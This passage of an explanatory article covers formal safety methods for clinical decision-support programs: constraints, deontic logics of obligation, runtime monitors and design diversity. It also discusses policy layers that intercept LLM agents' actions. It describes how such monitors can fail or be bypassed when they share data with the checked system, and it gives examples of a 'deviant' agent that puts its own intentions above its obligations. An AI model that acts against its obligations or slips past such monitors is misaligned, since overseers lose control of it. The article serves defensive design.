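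Checking a single action is fast because the time grows only with the number of its effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict, since constraints can speed up the planner by reducing its options, but they can also cause a much longer search that may never end. Tidying up can also fail because the planner chooses how to reach the goal before it plans the cleanup, so it may pick an irreversible method when a reversible one was available.

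The larger difficulty is that the planner needs all relevant information about the starting state, nothing else may change the world, and every action must have predictable effects. None of these assumptions holds in a hospital. For example, a plan that was safe on Friday can become unsafe if a ward doctor starts gentamicin on Saturday. Weld and Etzioni offered their scheme to illustrate how harm might be formalised, and named weakening these assumptions as the most important open problem. Until someone solves it, a chemotherapy program needs a filter on every change to the chart, even if its planner satisfies every constraint.

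### Hard constraints and overrides

A `dont-disturb` constraint is *hard*, meaning that no user can override it. If an action would violate an *overridable* constraint, the program blocks it until the user gives a reason, then records the reason and allows the action.

Some decisions clearly need a hard constraint. In the fatal accidents that Hammond and colleagues mention, staff injected an incorrect dose of methotrexate or another drug into the fluid around the spinal cord. No patient benefits from such a dose, so a firm upper limit rules out no useful treatment as long as the limit is correct. Clinical trials also need some firm constraints. Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt observe that clinicians need not follow every guideline rigorously, but that departures from a trial protocol can endanger patients or invalidate the statistics. The gentamicin constraint, however, should probably be overridable,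 because a patient might have an infection that no other available drug can treat.

Making every drug constraint hard would be impractical. According to a figure cited by Sutton and colleagues, up to 65 per cent of hospital inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful combination of drugs. A program that blocked all these combinations could disrupt the treatment of most patients on a ward, including many whose doctors had weighed the risk and accepted it. There is also no agreed standard for which combinations should trigger an alert.

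Overridable constraints have the opposite weakness, in that people override them. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, write that many systems produce so many warnings that doctors tire of them. Doctors who ignore or turn off the warnings may be more likely to be sued, while vendors may be reluctant to remove any for fear of being sued themselves. Developers who want clinicians to read the gentamicin warning therefore have to leave out many less important ones.

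Asking for a reason helps only if some reasons are unacceptable. The protocols that the OaSiS team reviewed rule out a few. One states that a raised level of bilirubin in the blood is not an acceptable reason to reduce the dose of etoposide, a chemotherapy drug, though a doctor may still reduce it for another reason. To apply this rule, a program has to represent the reason for a change as well as the change itself, and Hammond and colleagues admitted that they did not yet know how best to do this. Even then, the program would depend on doctors giving their real reasons, and a doctor in a hurry can pick a different one from the menu.

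Nurses sometimes do the same job by asking doctors about their orders. In *Electronic ordering and the management of treatment interdependencies*, a study of children's chemotherapy, staff described rigid rules about who could prescribe. Nurses also compared each dose with the protocol and, if the two differed, asked the doctor whether the difference was intentional. The hospital kept this check after it introduced electronic templates that should have made the orders match the protocol. One doctor recalled orders that looked fine on the screen until a nurse pointed out that they were out of sequence.

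## What can obligations express that constraints cannot?

Cancer protocols call for extra fluid before some chemotherapy drugs, such as cisplatin. Developers could add a constraint so that the program blocks cisplatin until the patient has had the fluid. However, staff who gave neither would satisfy the constraint, and the tumour would go untreated. The clinic also needs an obligation, which is something staff must do or bring about and can violate by doing nothing.

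Developers can turn some obligations into constraints by forbidding the state in which the task is still undone, such as "it is past noon and the patient has had no fluid". Such a constraint reveals the failure, but it leaves the program with an inconsistency and does not specify how to help the patient, who may already be receiving cisplatin. With an obligation, the program can record that staff had a duty, that they did not fulfil it and that they now have a different duty.

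### Duties of developers and duties of staff

For Fox and Thomson, every hazard that a HAZOP study finds creates an obligation for the developers. Suppose the study finds that the program might calculate a dose from an outdated weight. The developers have a *design obligation* to deal with this hazard, perhaps by making the program ask for a new weight whenever the latest one is more than a week old. They then have to demonstrate that the change works, for instance by entering a patient whose last weight is eight days old. If the program calculates a dose without asking for a new weight, the obligation is still open. Once the test succeeds, they have discharged the obligation and can record it in the safety case.

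A *run-time obligation* is something the running system or its users must do, often by a deadline. For example, the nurse must give the fluid before the cisplatin. This duty arises with each new patient, so nobody can fulfil it before the clinic opens.

Developers often meet a design obligation by creating a run-time one. If the hazard is dehydration, they may have the program instruct the nurse to give the fluid by noon. A test can show that the instruction appears on time, but not that a nurse will follow it. Fox and Thomson accept that careful design can't exclude harm in operation, because people may misuse a system or use it in situations that nobody foresaw. They therefore propose further obligations while the system is in use, and suggest meeting them through measures such as checking that users hold a current professional registration and keeping a record of decisions for later review.

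### The logic of the RED project

The richer logic that the OaSiS team experimented with was meant to capture the obligations, permissions and authorisations that often appear in cancer protocols. It was a *modal logic*, which adds operators to ordinary logic to express, for example, that something is obligatory or that it is true at a certain time. Hammond and colleagues list six operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
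|---|---|
| `[RECO] a` | The program can recommend action *a* |
| `[SAFE] a` | Action *a* is safe |
| `[AUTH] a` | Someone has authorised action *a* |
| `[PREF] (a, b)` | Action *a* is preferable to action *b* |
| `[OBLG] f` | Action or property *f* is obligatory |
| `[t1, t2] f` | Someone does *f*, or *f* is true, during the interval from *t1* to *t2* |

Safety and authorisation need separate operators because an antibiotic might be perfectly safe for a patient although no doctor has authorised it.

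Logicians explain operators like these with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could be. In the RED logic, an action changes one world into another. Suppose a patient has had no fluid. If the nurse sets up a drip, the result is a world in which the patient is getting fluid, and if the nurse goes to a meeting, the result is a different world. The logic links the present world to the permissible ones, and on the usual reading, something is obligatory if it is true in all of them. Hammond and colleagues chose this approach because a patient's condition changes often, and they thought classical logic lacked a proper account of change. *Safety Logics* (Bell and Huang, 1998) later defined "safe" itself in terms of possible worlds.

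Suppose that a patient's cisplatin is due at noon and that staff have to give the fluid during the four hours before it. These times are only illustrative. The duty combines two of the operators:

```
[OBLG] [8,12] give(fluid)
```

Staff are obliged to give the fluid between 8 and 12 o'clock. Without the 12 o'clock deadline, nobody could ever say that the staff had broken this obligation, because they might still give the fluid later.

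The duty operator has a practical drawback in OaSiS, which is written in Prolog. Prolog uses a restricted form of *first-order logic*, which describes things, their properties and the relations between them. Hammond and colleagues could translate their formulas about safety, recommendation, authorisation and time into first-order logic by rewriting the operator as an ordinary property or relation. For example, `[SAFE] gentamicin` could become `safe(gentamicin)`. They state that no such translation exists in general for formulas about duty or preference.

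They give no proof, but a simple example suggests the difficulty. If a programmer stores `obligatory(fluid_and_blood_test)` as a fact, the program has only a label. It cannot infer from the label that giving the fluid is obligatory, because that conclusion depends on what is true across all the permissible worlds. Similarly, a preference depends on a comparison between worlds, not on a property of either drug. The limit applies to the logic as the RED team defined it. For some simpler logics of obligation, a programmer can treat each world as an object and write the first-order sentence "in every permissible world, staff give the fluid".

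### When staff miss the deadline

It is now one o'clock. The cisplatin started on time, but nobody gave the fluid. Suppose the clinic's rules now require staff to monitor the patient's kidneys closely for a day. Philosophers call this a *contrary-to-duty* obligation because it applies only when someone has failed in another duty. Safety engineers need such obligations because patients are often in most danger after something has gone wrong.

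Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) explain in *Algorithmic Ethics* why treating "obligatory" as "necessary" fails, although many tools for checking software already handle necessity. Whatever is necessary is also true, so a program that did this would infer from the duty to give the fluid that staff had given it. If the patient's record showed that they had not, the program would have a contradiction, from which classical logic allows it to derive anything.

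*Standard deontic logic*, the textbook logic of obligation, avoids this mistake. In this logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and the actual world need not be ideal. It also has an axiom that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. But in 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic goes wrong when people break their duties. In his example, a man called Jones ought to go and help his neighbours but does not (*A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

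The same puzzle can arise in the clinic. Let *f* mean that staff give the fluid and *m* that they do the extra kidney monitoring. O means "it ought to be that".

1. Staff ought to give the fluid: `O f`.
2. It ought to be that if staff give the fluid, they do not do the extra monitoring, which would mean needless blood tests: `O (f → not m)`.
3. If staff do not give the fluid, they ought to do the extra monitoring: `not f → O m`.
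4. Staff do not give the fluid: `not f`.

All four sentences could easily be true of the same patient. Standard deontic logic nevertheless derives a contradiction from them:

- By sentence 4, staff do not give the fluid. Sentence 3 therefore applies, and the extra monitoring is obligatory: `O m`.
- By sentence 1, staff give the fluid in every ideal world. By sentence 2, whenever they give it in an ideal world, they do not do the extra monitoring. It follows that they ought not to do it: `O not m`.
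- The monitoring is therefore both obligatory and forbidden, which the axiom rules out.

The trouble is that the logic defines every duty by what happens in ideal worlds, and in those worlds nobody forgets the fluid.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* examines some quick repairs, none of which works well. Dropping the axiom still leaves the monitoring both obligatory and forbidden. In the usual systems, one such dilemma also makes everything both obligatory and forbidden, so for any drug, the program could derive both a duty to give it and a duty to withhold it.

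They can also rewrite sentence 3 as `O (not f → m)`, so that the whole conditional is obligatory. This removes the contradiction but makes the sentence trivially true. Staff give the fluid in every ideal world, so any conditional that begins "if they do not give the fluid" is automatically true there. For the same reason, the program could also derive `O (not f → send the patient home)`.

Another odd result is that the duty to give the fluid and the duty to monitor together imply that staff ought to do both, although the extra monitoring is only for patients who did not get the fluid.

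### Later treatments of missed duties

Many later logics have a special operator for conditional duties. `O(m / not f)` means that staff ought to do the extra monitoring, given that they do not give the fluid. To evaluate it, the program sets aside the worlds in which staff gave the fluid and looks for the best of those that remain. *On Chisholm's paradox* gives the underlying idea that duties depend on "the best world we can 'get to' from this world", not on a perfect one.

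The program still needs a way to determine when the conditional duty becomes an actual one. In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a logic with two kinds of obligation. In the clinic, it would yield an *ideal* obligation to give the fluid and skip the extra monitoring, and an *actual* obligation to monitor. These do not contradict each other, but the actual obligation can arise as soon as staff decide not to give the fluid. A nurse who decided this at nine o'clock would no longer have an actual duty to give the fluid, even with three hours left to change the decision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes obligations too easy to get rid of.

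A better condition is that the failure must be *settled*, meaning that nobody can prevent it any more. The duty to give the fluid then applies until noon, when the duty to monitor replaces it. This suits run-time obligations because most of them have deadlines, and the RED logic already had an operator for intervals. It doesn't help when both duties apply at the same time, with no deadline to separate them. For example, staff ought not to keep gentamicin in the cisplatin room, but if they do, they ought to lock it up.

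Some logicians instead use *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can make the program withdraw a conclusion. Once the program records that staff did not give the fluid, Daniel Bonevac's 1998 version would yield the duty to monitor and no longer yield the duty not to monitor. That removes the contradiction, but according to the encyclopedia, it may confuse a duty that someone has *violated* with one that another rule has *defeated*. A hospital investigating the case needs to know which happened, because staff made a mistake if they forgot the fluid but were right not to give it if the patient's heart condition ruled it out.

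A notation designed for legal reasoning makes the violation explicit. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to encode laws for robots. The clinic's rule would look like this:

```
cisplatin_planned ⇒ (obligatory) give_fluid ⊗ monitor_kidneys
```

The symbol ⊗ means that what follows it compensates for a failure to do what comes before it. Staff ought to give the fluid, and if they violate that duty, they are obliged to do the monitoring instead. Developers could add another step to the chain, such as calling a kidney specialist, in case staff don't do the monitoring either.

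None of these logics is generally accepted. *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (2014) argues that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how the meaning of "ought" changes with context. The developers of a clinical program need only a logic that handles the duties in their own protocols, and they can test it on each duty that staff might miss.

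### Rules for self-driving cars

The most detailed machine analysis of safety obligations discussed here concerns cars. Mobileye, a division of Intel, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas summarise the rules roughly as follows:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
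3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.
6. When changing lanes, you need not wait forever for a perfect gap.

They left out the rules on visibility and on avoiding accidents because these were too vague to formalise.

They translated the others into *dominance act utilitarianism*, a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed. The logic represents the future as a branching tree, in which each path is a possible course of events with a number for how good it is. An action rules out some of the paths. One action *dominates* another if it is better whatever the other road users do, and an action is *optimal* if nothing dominates it. A car ought to ensure something if every optimal action guarantees it.

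The logic in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) handles a missed duty by working out the duties again from the current situation. In one example, a car is behind a slower one and could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. Staying behind is better, so the car ought not to change lanes. If it does so anyway, the best remaining paths are those on which it soon moves back, so it now ought to move back. This second duty doesn't need a separate rule. However, anything that is true on every path of every optimal action also becomes an obligation, even an incidental fact such as how much energy the motor uses.

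Translating the rules exposed gaps in them. "Right of way is given, not taken" would bring traffic to a standstill if nobody gave it, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added an obligation on the drivers as a group to give it to someone. Their first version of the prohibition on taking right of way required each car either not to proceed or to have everyone's consent. A car skidding on a wet road cannot avoid proceeding, so this version would have obliged it to make everyone else give way. They reworded the rule so that a car must not proceed if it has not been given the right of way.

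The rule about gaps was also ambiguous. The 2020 formalisation made it an obligation, so a car would sometimes have to force its way in. The 2021 version made it a permission, which lets a car drive assertively without requiring it to.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main objection is that RSS makes a car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and other cars. The car need not refrain from helping to cause a crash between two others, for example by braking repeatedly until one car behind it runs into another. In Horty's logic, deliberately not refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so they conclude that the rules allow a car to facilitate such accidents.

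The gap in the rules seems real, but the proof covers less than the example suggests. In the formula, a car facilitates an accident only if its action guarantees the accident. Repeated braking makes a crash more likely but rarely certain, because the drivers behind can still react in time.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also studied how duties carry over from one moment to the next. In this logic, an unmet duty may lapse even while it can still be met, which most people would not expect. Suppose that staff ought to give the fluid at some point in the morning, do not give it at nine and could still give it at ten. The duty may not persist, because the program recalculates the best options at ten, and the best might now be to postpone the cisplatin. The duty is sure to carry over if staff have acted optimally so far and could not have given the fluid earlier.

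Finally, they wrote a program that checks whether a controller has a particular obligation, not whether it will fulfil it. They tried the program on a published controller that lets a car join a motorway, cruise and leave. The controller had no obligation to avoid a collision at the next moment, except after it had safely given up trying to join. Another driver might hit the car whatever the controller did, and the logic assigns an obligation only to an agent that can guarantee the result.

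They then changed the controller's model so that a second car usually avoided collisions, and gave a high value to yielding. The obligation to avoid a collision at the next moment now held at the critical point of the merge. But a strong preference for defensive driving could also remove the permission to leave the motorway early, which an ambulance might need. With different values, the car was permitted to drive aggressively and was no longer obliged to avoid the collision. Designers can use the program to see what duties their numbers imply, but they still have to decide whether those duties are right.

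### When duties conflict

The conflict in Chisholm's puzzle comes from the logic, but staff also face real conflicts. Suppose a patient due for cisplatin has a weak heart. The cancer protocol requires staff to give a large volume of fluid before noon, but the heart specialist's plan requires them to limit fluids.

The developers can give one duty priority over the other, although a fixed order has the same weakness for duties as for constraints. How they record the order also matters. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, note that many policy systems settle conflicts by the order of the rules in a list, or by a number attached to each rule. Neither method shows why one rule should take priority. In their own system, AgenticRei, the priority is a separate rule that people can inspect and a higher authority can govern. For example,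 one policy forbids the export of regulated data, but a permission overrides it if the compliance authority named in the policy has approved the export.

AgenticRei also has *dispensations*, which release someone from an obligation. For the patient with a weak heart, a consultant could grant a dispensation from the duty to give the full volume of fluid. A nurse who then gives less violates no obligation, so the program need not treat the case as a missed duty.

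An agent's obligations can also conflict with its intentions. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* calls an agent *social* if it puts its obligations first, *deviant* if it puts its intentions first and *realistic* if it puts its beliefs first. For example, a scheduling program might intend to finish the clinic by noon but be obliged to wait for a patient's fluid before starting the cisplatin. A social program would wait, while a deviant one would start the cisplatin without the fluid.

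*Argumentation* gives a program a way to resolve a conflict from the facts of the case. It collects arguments for and against each option, notes which ones attack each other, and keeps those it can defend. In this case it might proceed as follows:

1. One argument supports the full volume of fluid because cisplatin patients become dehydrated.
2. A second opposes it because the patient has a weak heart. The two arguments attack each other.
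3. A recent scan shows that the heart has recovered, which undermines the second argument.
4. Nothing attacks the evidence from the scan, so the program accepts it, drops the objection and recommends the full volume.

If someone then discovers that the scan belonged to another patient, the objection returns and the program is back at a tie, which a priority or a doctor must break. The program's advantage over a fixed ranking is that it can change its recommendation with the evidence and show which argument made the difference. Protocol authors can also exclude some arguments in advance, as with the rule that raised bilirubin is not a reason to reduce etoposide.

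Where nobody knows the relevant facts, probabilities may be more useful. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) describes a logic in which an agent ought to take the action with the highest expected value. One of its applications is the Miners' Puzzle. In the usual version, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as water rises, and rescuers think each shaft is equally likely. They can block one shaft, which saves all ten miners if they choose correctly and drowns all ten otherwise. If they block neither, one miner dies.

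Blocking either shaft saves 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 miners on average, and blocking neither saves nine. On expected value, the rescuers ought to block neither. Dominance act utilitarianism, as used for the cars, would give them no such duty, because no option is better than another wherever the miners are. All three options therefore count as optimal.

Cignarale proves that the logic's inference rules are sound and complete (they yield every conclusion its definitions support and no others), but the proof does not show that the numbers are correct.

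### Obligations for software agents

AgenticRei comes closest to bringing such obligations into working agents. It is a prototype for language-model agents that can use software tools and send each other messages. A separate layer of ordinary software intercepts each action before it happens and checks it against the policy. The layer blocks any action that no rule permits, and the language model takes no part in the decision.

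Common policy languages can permit or forbid an action, but, according to Joshi and colleagues, they have no built-in way to express what someone must do afterwards. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the head of information security. The AgenticRei layer attaches this duty to the permission. When the agent installs software, the layer permits it, adds a reminder of the duty to the result the agent receives, and starts a timer. If the agent misses the deadline, the system raises the matter with someone else.

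The system enforces permissions more firmly than obligations. It can stop a forbidden installation whatever the language model does, but it relies on the model to act on the reminder. If the model doesn't, the software is already on the machine and the system can only escalate. Developers could have the layer automatically carry out a simple duty, such as sending a notice, but not one that takes judgement, such as checking whether the new software has caused problems.

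Joshi and colleagues illustrate the policies with examples and report preliminary timings of under ten milliseconds per decision on a single machine. Their prototype only simulates credential checks, and they were still connecting it to the systems companies use to run agents. This evidence shows that a program can evaluate such policies quickly, but not that agents fulfil their duties more often.

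Some recent work uses the word "obligation" for what is really a constraint. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five obligations for agents. Each allows an action, such as deleting files, paying money or sending data outside an organisation, only if someone approved it earlier. An agent that never does anything therefore satisfies all five. The paper checks these conditions against recordings of past runs, without running any agents. The conditions are useful but need refinement, because a general approval doesn't establish that anyone approved this particular deletion, or did so recently.

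## What checks the decisions while the system is running?

The layer that intercepts actions in AgenticRei is a *run-time monitor*, a separate component that checks decisions or actions during operation and can issue a warning or block them. The chemotherapy program needs one too, even if its developers have tested it thoroughly and met every design obligation, because they did that work before the patient arrived.

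Staff may misuse the program, for example by running an adult protocol for a child. Fox and Thomson add that its advice may not suit a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, and a patient's condition can change between tests.

Limiting access prevents some misuse. Fox and Thomson suggest that a supplier could admit anyone who accepts its terms, only users whose qualifications it can verify, or only people and organisations that have signed a contract. The first option does little, since anyone can click "accept". Neither of the other two would stop a qualified oncologist from picking the wrong protocol.

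### The domino model

In *Safe and Sound*, Fox and Das describe an agent's decision-making as a cycle, known as the domino model. For a patient with a low white cell count who is due for cisplatin, one turn of the cycle might go like this:

1. The program starts from its *beliefs*, which are the facts it holds about the patient. The white cell count is low and cisplatin is due today.
2. These beliefs give rise to a *goal*, which is to prevent infection.
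3. The program generates *options* for achieving the goal: gentamicin, the kidney-safe drug B, or no antibiotic.
4. It constructs *arguments* for and against each option.
5. It compares the arguments and makes a *decision*, in this case for drug B.
6. The decision leads to a *plan*, such as giving the first dose this morning and repeating the blood count in two days.
7. A nurse carries out each *action* in the plan. The results become new beliefs, and the cycle begins again.

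Safety knowledge can enter this cycle in several places, including where goals are set. For example, if a blood test shows that the patient's kidney function has worsened, a rule can turn that belief into the goal of protecting the kidneys, even though nobody asked for a decision about them.

It can also veto an option. *Delivering clinical decision support services* (Fox, Glasspool and colleagues, 2010) describes ranking options by counting the arguments for and against each, and reports that this simple method often works very well. But gentamicin might be cheap, in stock and familiar to the nurses, and those three small advantages would outnumber one serious danger. Fox and colleagues therefore allow the final commitment to depend on safety criteria as well as relative merit. A veto excludes gentamicin however many arguments favour it.

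Safety knowledge can change or interrupt a plan. Fox and colleagues give a rule that came from Hammond's review of more than 50 cancer protocols. If doing action A before action B has a hazardous effect, the program should schedule A after B. For cisplatin and taxol, the rule puts taxol first, which is the order staff already follow. If a worrying result arrives while the plan is under way, a similar rule can suspend the remaining actions.

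One check at the start would not be enough for a long course of treatment. Fox and colleagues modelled the care of women with suspected breast cancer and found more than 65 points at which a wrong or badly coordinated decision could harm the patient.

All these checks run inside the program and rely on its data. If the program has the wrong weight for a patient, it will calculate the wrong dose and compare it with the wrong limit. Railway engineers in Austria dealt with this kind of problem by running the check in a separate channel.

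### The ELEKTRA safety bag

A railway interlocking controls signals and points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another) so that trains never get conflicting routes. Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking, ELEKTRA, in 1985. One of its two channels computes commands, such as setting the points for a route and turning its signal green. The other, the *safety bag*, checks those commands against if-then rules before they take effect. An early prototype had 100 to 200 rules. A rule might forbid a green signal unless all the points on the route are locked and no other train has a route across it.

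The safety bag has an easier task than the first channel, which must find a way to carry out whatever the signaller requests. The safety bag only has to determine whether a proposed command is dangerous, so engineers can keep its rules short enough to review one at a time.

Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, explain that Alcatel based the two channels on different designs to meet the strict safety requirements for interlockings. Two copies of one program would contain the same design faults, so both would produce the same wrong command and neither would detect the error. Copies do help when hardware breaks, so ELEKTRA runs three at once. If one fails, the others can carry on, and the system can recover without stopping the trains.

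The interlocking at Rome's Termini station uses diversity in another way. According to Powell, Arlat and colleagues in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, separate teams used different languages to write the software for its three central units, which decide by majority vote. This requires three programs that can each do the whole job, whereas a safety bag requires only one, plus a set of safety rules.

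The first ELEKTRA system went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by 1995. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports the delivery of an interlocking to the marshalling yard at Wels, which has 188 sets of points. Alcatel called it the largest electronic interlocking in Austria. Thales' later product page, *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90*, lists ELEKTRA at safety integrity level 4, the highest.

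This record shows that a rule-based checker can work in a commercial safety system for many years. It doesn't include how many dangerous or harmless commands the safety bag stopped, so nobody can tell from it how much of the system's safety comes from the checker rather than from careful development. Such evidence is scarce for diverse systems in general. Powell and colleagues point out that the relevant failures are hopefully very rare, so researchers have to collect data for a long time.

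### Guardians, black boxes and monitors

Fox and Thomson propose "guardian" functions for some clinical systems. A guardian can monitor how people use the program, flag unusual events, and intervene if a decision looks inappropriate or if nobody has acted on a hazard. Detecting a failure to act requires more than checking commands. If staff forget to give the fluid before cisplatin, there is no order to check, so the guardian has to use the patient's record and the current time to detect that the fluid is overdue.

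Fox and Thomson propose building the guardian into the application, which is cheaper than using a separate channel but makes the guardian more likely to fail when the application does.

They also borrow the idea of a black box recorder from transport. A *clinical audit trail* records the patient data, decisions and orders that someone may later need to review. An *operations audit trail* records the program's internal steps and its exchanges with other systems, with the time of each. Both trails can help to protect later patients, but not the patient being treated at the time.

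Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes a fuller architecture. Adelard, a safety consultancy, had mainly learned models in mind, but its three kinds of monitor suit a rule-based program as well:

- An *environment monitor* checks that the system is working in the conditions it was designed for. In the clinic, it would confirm that the protocol covers this patient and that the blood results are recent.
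- A *health monitor* checks the system's internal state for signs of trouble, such as a decision that rests on many missing facts.
- A *behaviour monitor* checks the output against fixed limits, such as the maximum dose of cisplatin.

Adelard distinguishes the region where a system is safe from the region where it is effective. The *operational envelope*, where the system normally works, should lie inside both. Suppose doses of up to 90 milligrams are safe for a particular cancer patient and doses of at least 60 are effective. The envelope then runs from 60 to 90 milligrams. A monitor that enforced only the upper limit would always accept a dose of zero, even though this would let the tumour grow.

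The envelope is easy to define when it depends on a single number. A real decision also depends on the patient's weight, kidney function, other drugs and previous treatment, and Adelard regards finding a boundary that accounts for such data as a significant challenge. A tighter boundary is easier to monitor but rules out more of the decisions that make the system useful.

### One order through the monitor

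In this example, the patient's ward doctor started gentamicin on Saturday. On Monday morning, the program recommends a full dose of cisplatin based on Thursday's kidney result, and the oncologist signs the order. The monitor runs on a separate computer and reads the ward's drug record directly. The table shows how the monitor handles the order. The times and responses are illustrative, not clinical guidance.

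| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Order: cisplatin, full dose, Monday 10:00. Last kidney test: Thursday 09:00. Ward record: gentamicin given on Saturday at 18:00 |
| Check | Has the patient received a kidney-damaging drug since the last kidney test? Yes |
| Verdict | Hold the order |
| Safe fallback | The infusion does not start. The monitor requests an urgent kidney test and alerts the oncologist, then a second doctor if nobody responds within 30 minutes |
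| Log entry | Monday 09:42. Order held. Constraint: kidney test older than last kidney-damaging drug. Evidence: gentamicin, Saturday 18:00. Oncologist alerted |

The new kidney result arrives at 11:30 and satisfies this constraint. But if the patient is still taking gentamicin, the order violates the constraint against giving the two drugs together. The monitor therefore has to rerun all its checks whenever the data change, and should not release the order just because the original problem is gone.

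The log lets the hospital find out why the program gave bad advice. The clinical trail contains the recommendation, the oncologist's order and the reason for the hold. The operations trail might show that the ward's drug record never reached the program over the weekend. The developers would then repair the connection and leave the rules, which were correct, unchanged.

### How independent is the checker?

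Suppose the program produces one dangerous order in 1,000, and that in tests the monitor misses one dangerous order in 100. If the two fail independently, one order in 100,000 will be dangerous and reach the patient. If instead half of the dangerous orders come from a gap in the program's list of kidney-damaging drugs, and the monitor uses the same list, the monitor will miss all of those. About one order in 2,000 will then be dangerous and reach the patient, 50 times as many.

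Experiments with software support this concern. Usually, separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the researchers then looked for faults the programs shared. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes one experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of a missile-launch program. The results firmly contradicted the assumption that the versions would fail independently, because the programmers had tended to make similar mistakes. Critics objected that the programmers were students, but a theoretical analysis supported the finding by showing that if some inputs are harder to handle than others, different programs will tend to fail on the same ones.

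A poor specification can mislead every team that works from it. In an experiment on shutting down a nuclear reactor, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the programming errors, but 10 of the 18 faults that remained were specification faults.

Programs can also fail together when their errors have nothing to do with each other. Bishop traced one cause to outputs that depend on any of several conditions. Imagine that the program and the monitor should each raise a warning if a patient has at least one of ten risk factors. Each gets the patient's age wrong in one case in 100, for unrelated reasons. The error makes no difference to a patient with another risk factor, who gets the warning anyway. If only one patient in 20 has no other risk factor, the arithmetic is as follows:

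- Each component gives a wrong result for 1/100 × 1/20, or one patient in 2,000.
- If those failures were independent, both would be wrong for one patient in 4 million.
- In fact, both are wrong for 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/20, or one patient in 200,000.

The two fail together 20 times as often as independence predicts, because the same patients expose both errors.

These experiments compared programs that did the same job. A safety checker does a different job, so it may share fewer faults with the program it checks, but the experiments did not measure how many fewer. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that diversity clearly brings some gain in reliability, but that the size of the gain is disputed and the reliability of any particular system remains difficult to evaluate. A developer should therefore not multiply the two failure rates and present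 the result as evidence of safety.

What designers can do is look for everything the two components share and separate the parts that matter most. Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a consultancy's guide, recommends a different specification, programming language and set of development tools for the monitor. In the clinic, different knowledge and data probably matter more than a different language:

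| What the program and monitor share | What could get past both | What designers can separate |
|---|---|---|
| The drug list | A kidney-damaging drug that nobody recorded | A second list with its own source and reviewer |
| The patient record | An outdated weight | A new weight, measured on the day |
| The hazard analysis | A danger that the analysts missed | A second analysis by another team |
| The computer | A crash that stops the program and its check | A separate machine |

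Keeping the monitor separate from the system it checks adds to the cost. Powell and colleagues cite a study of one working fault-tolerant system in which diversity raised the cost of development, from functional specification to system testing, by between 42 and 71 per cent. A small monitor should cost less than a second full program. But if it has its own drug list, both lists must be updated, and whenever one falls behind, the monitor may stop a safe order or pass a dangerous one.

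A designer can also make the program and its monitor err in opposite directions. In another experiment that Bishop describes, some pairs of faults never caused failures at the same time, because one program always erred towards "yes" and the other towards "no". Similarly, if the program treats a missing fact as harmless, the monitor can treat it as a reason to stop. This makes a fact missing from both less dangerous, but the system stops more often.

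### When stopping is also dangerous

Two programs that stop whenever they disagree can be safer than three that follow the majority. Suppose that each version of a program has a 90 per cent chance of being free of faults and, pessimistically, that faulty versions all fail alike. Bishop calculates that the pair is then unsafe only if both programs are faulty, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The group of three is unsafe if at least two are faulty, which has a probability of 2.8 per cent. However, in 18 per cent of pairs exactly one program is faulty, and those pairs will sometimes stop unnecessarily.

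A railway can accept this because a train that stops at a red signal is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. Powell and colleagues describe how Airbus handled the problem in the A320. Each flight control computer has two lanes with differently designed programs. Both lanes calculate the commands, but only one drives the control surfaces. If their results diverge, the computer cuts off its own output and another computer takes over. Four computers of two types, from different manufacturers, can control the aircraft's pitch, and they contain four different programs between them. If every computer fails, the pilots still have a limited manual backup.

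The aircraft's safe fallback is therefore a working replacement. The computer in charge also sends the others regular messages so they can detect when it stops running. A clinical monitor needs a similar signal, because if it crashes, staff could easily mistake the absence of a warning for approval.

Chemotherapy is more like flying than rail travel, because stopping can be dangerous. Delaying cisplatin for a few hours to wait for a kidney test may do little harm, but delaying it for weeks could let the tumour grow. An infected patient with few white cells may not be able to wait even a few hours for an antibiotic. Using the same "hold" command for every drug would therefore be dangerous, although it would be simple to program.

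The hospital could approve a substitute antibiotic in advance. If the monitor stops gentamicin, it immediately offers drug B, so the patient isn't left untreated while doctors discuss the kidneys. Someone has to check beforehand that drug B is in stock and suits patients with common allergies.

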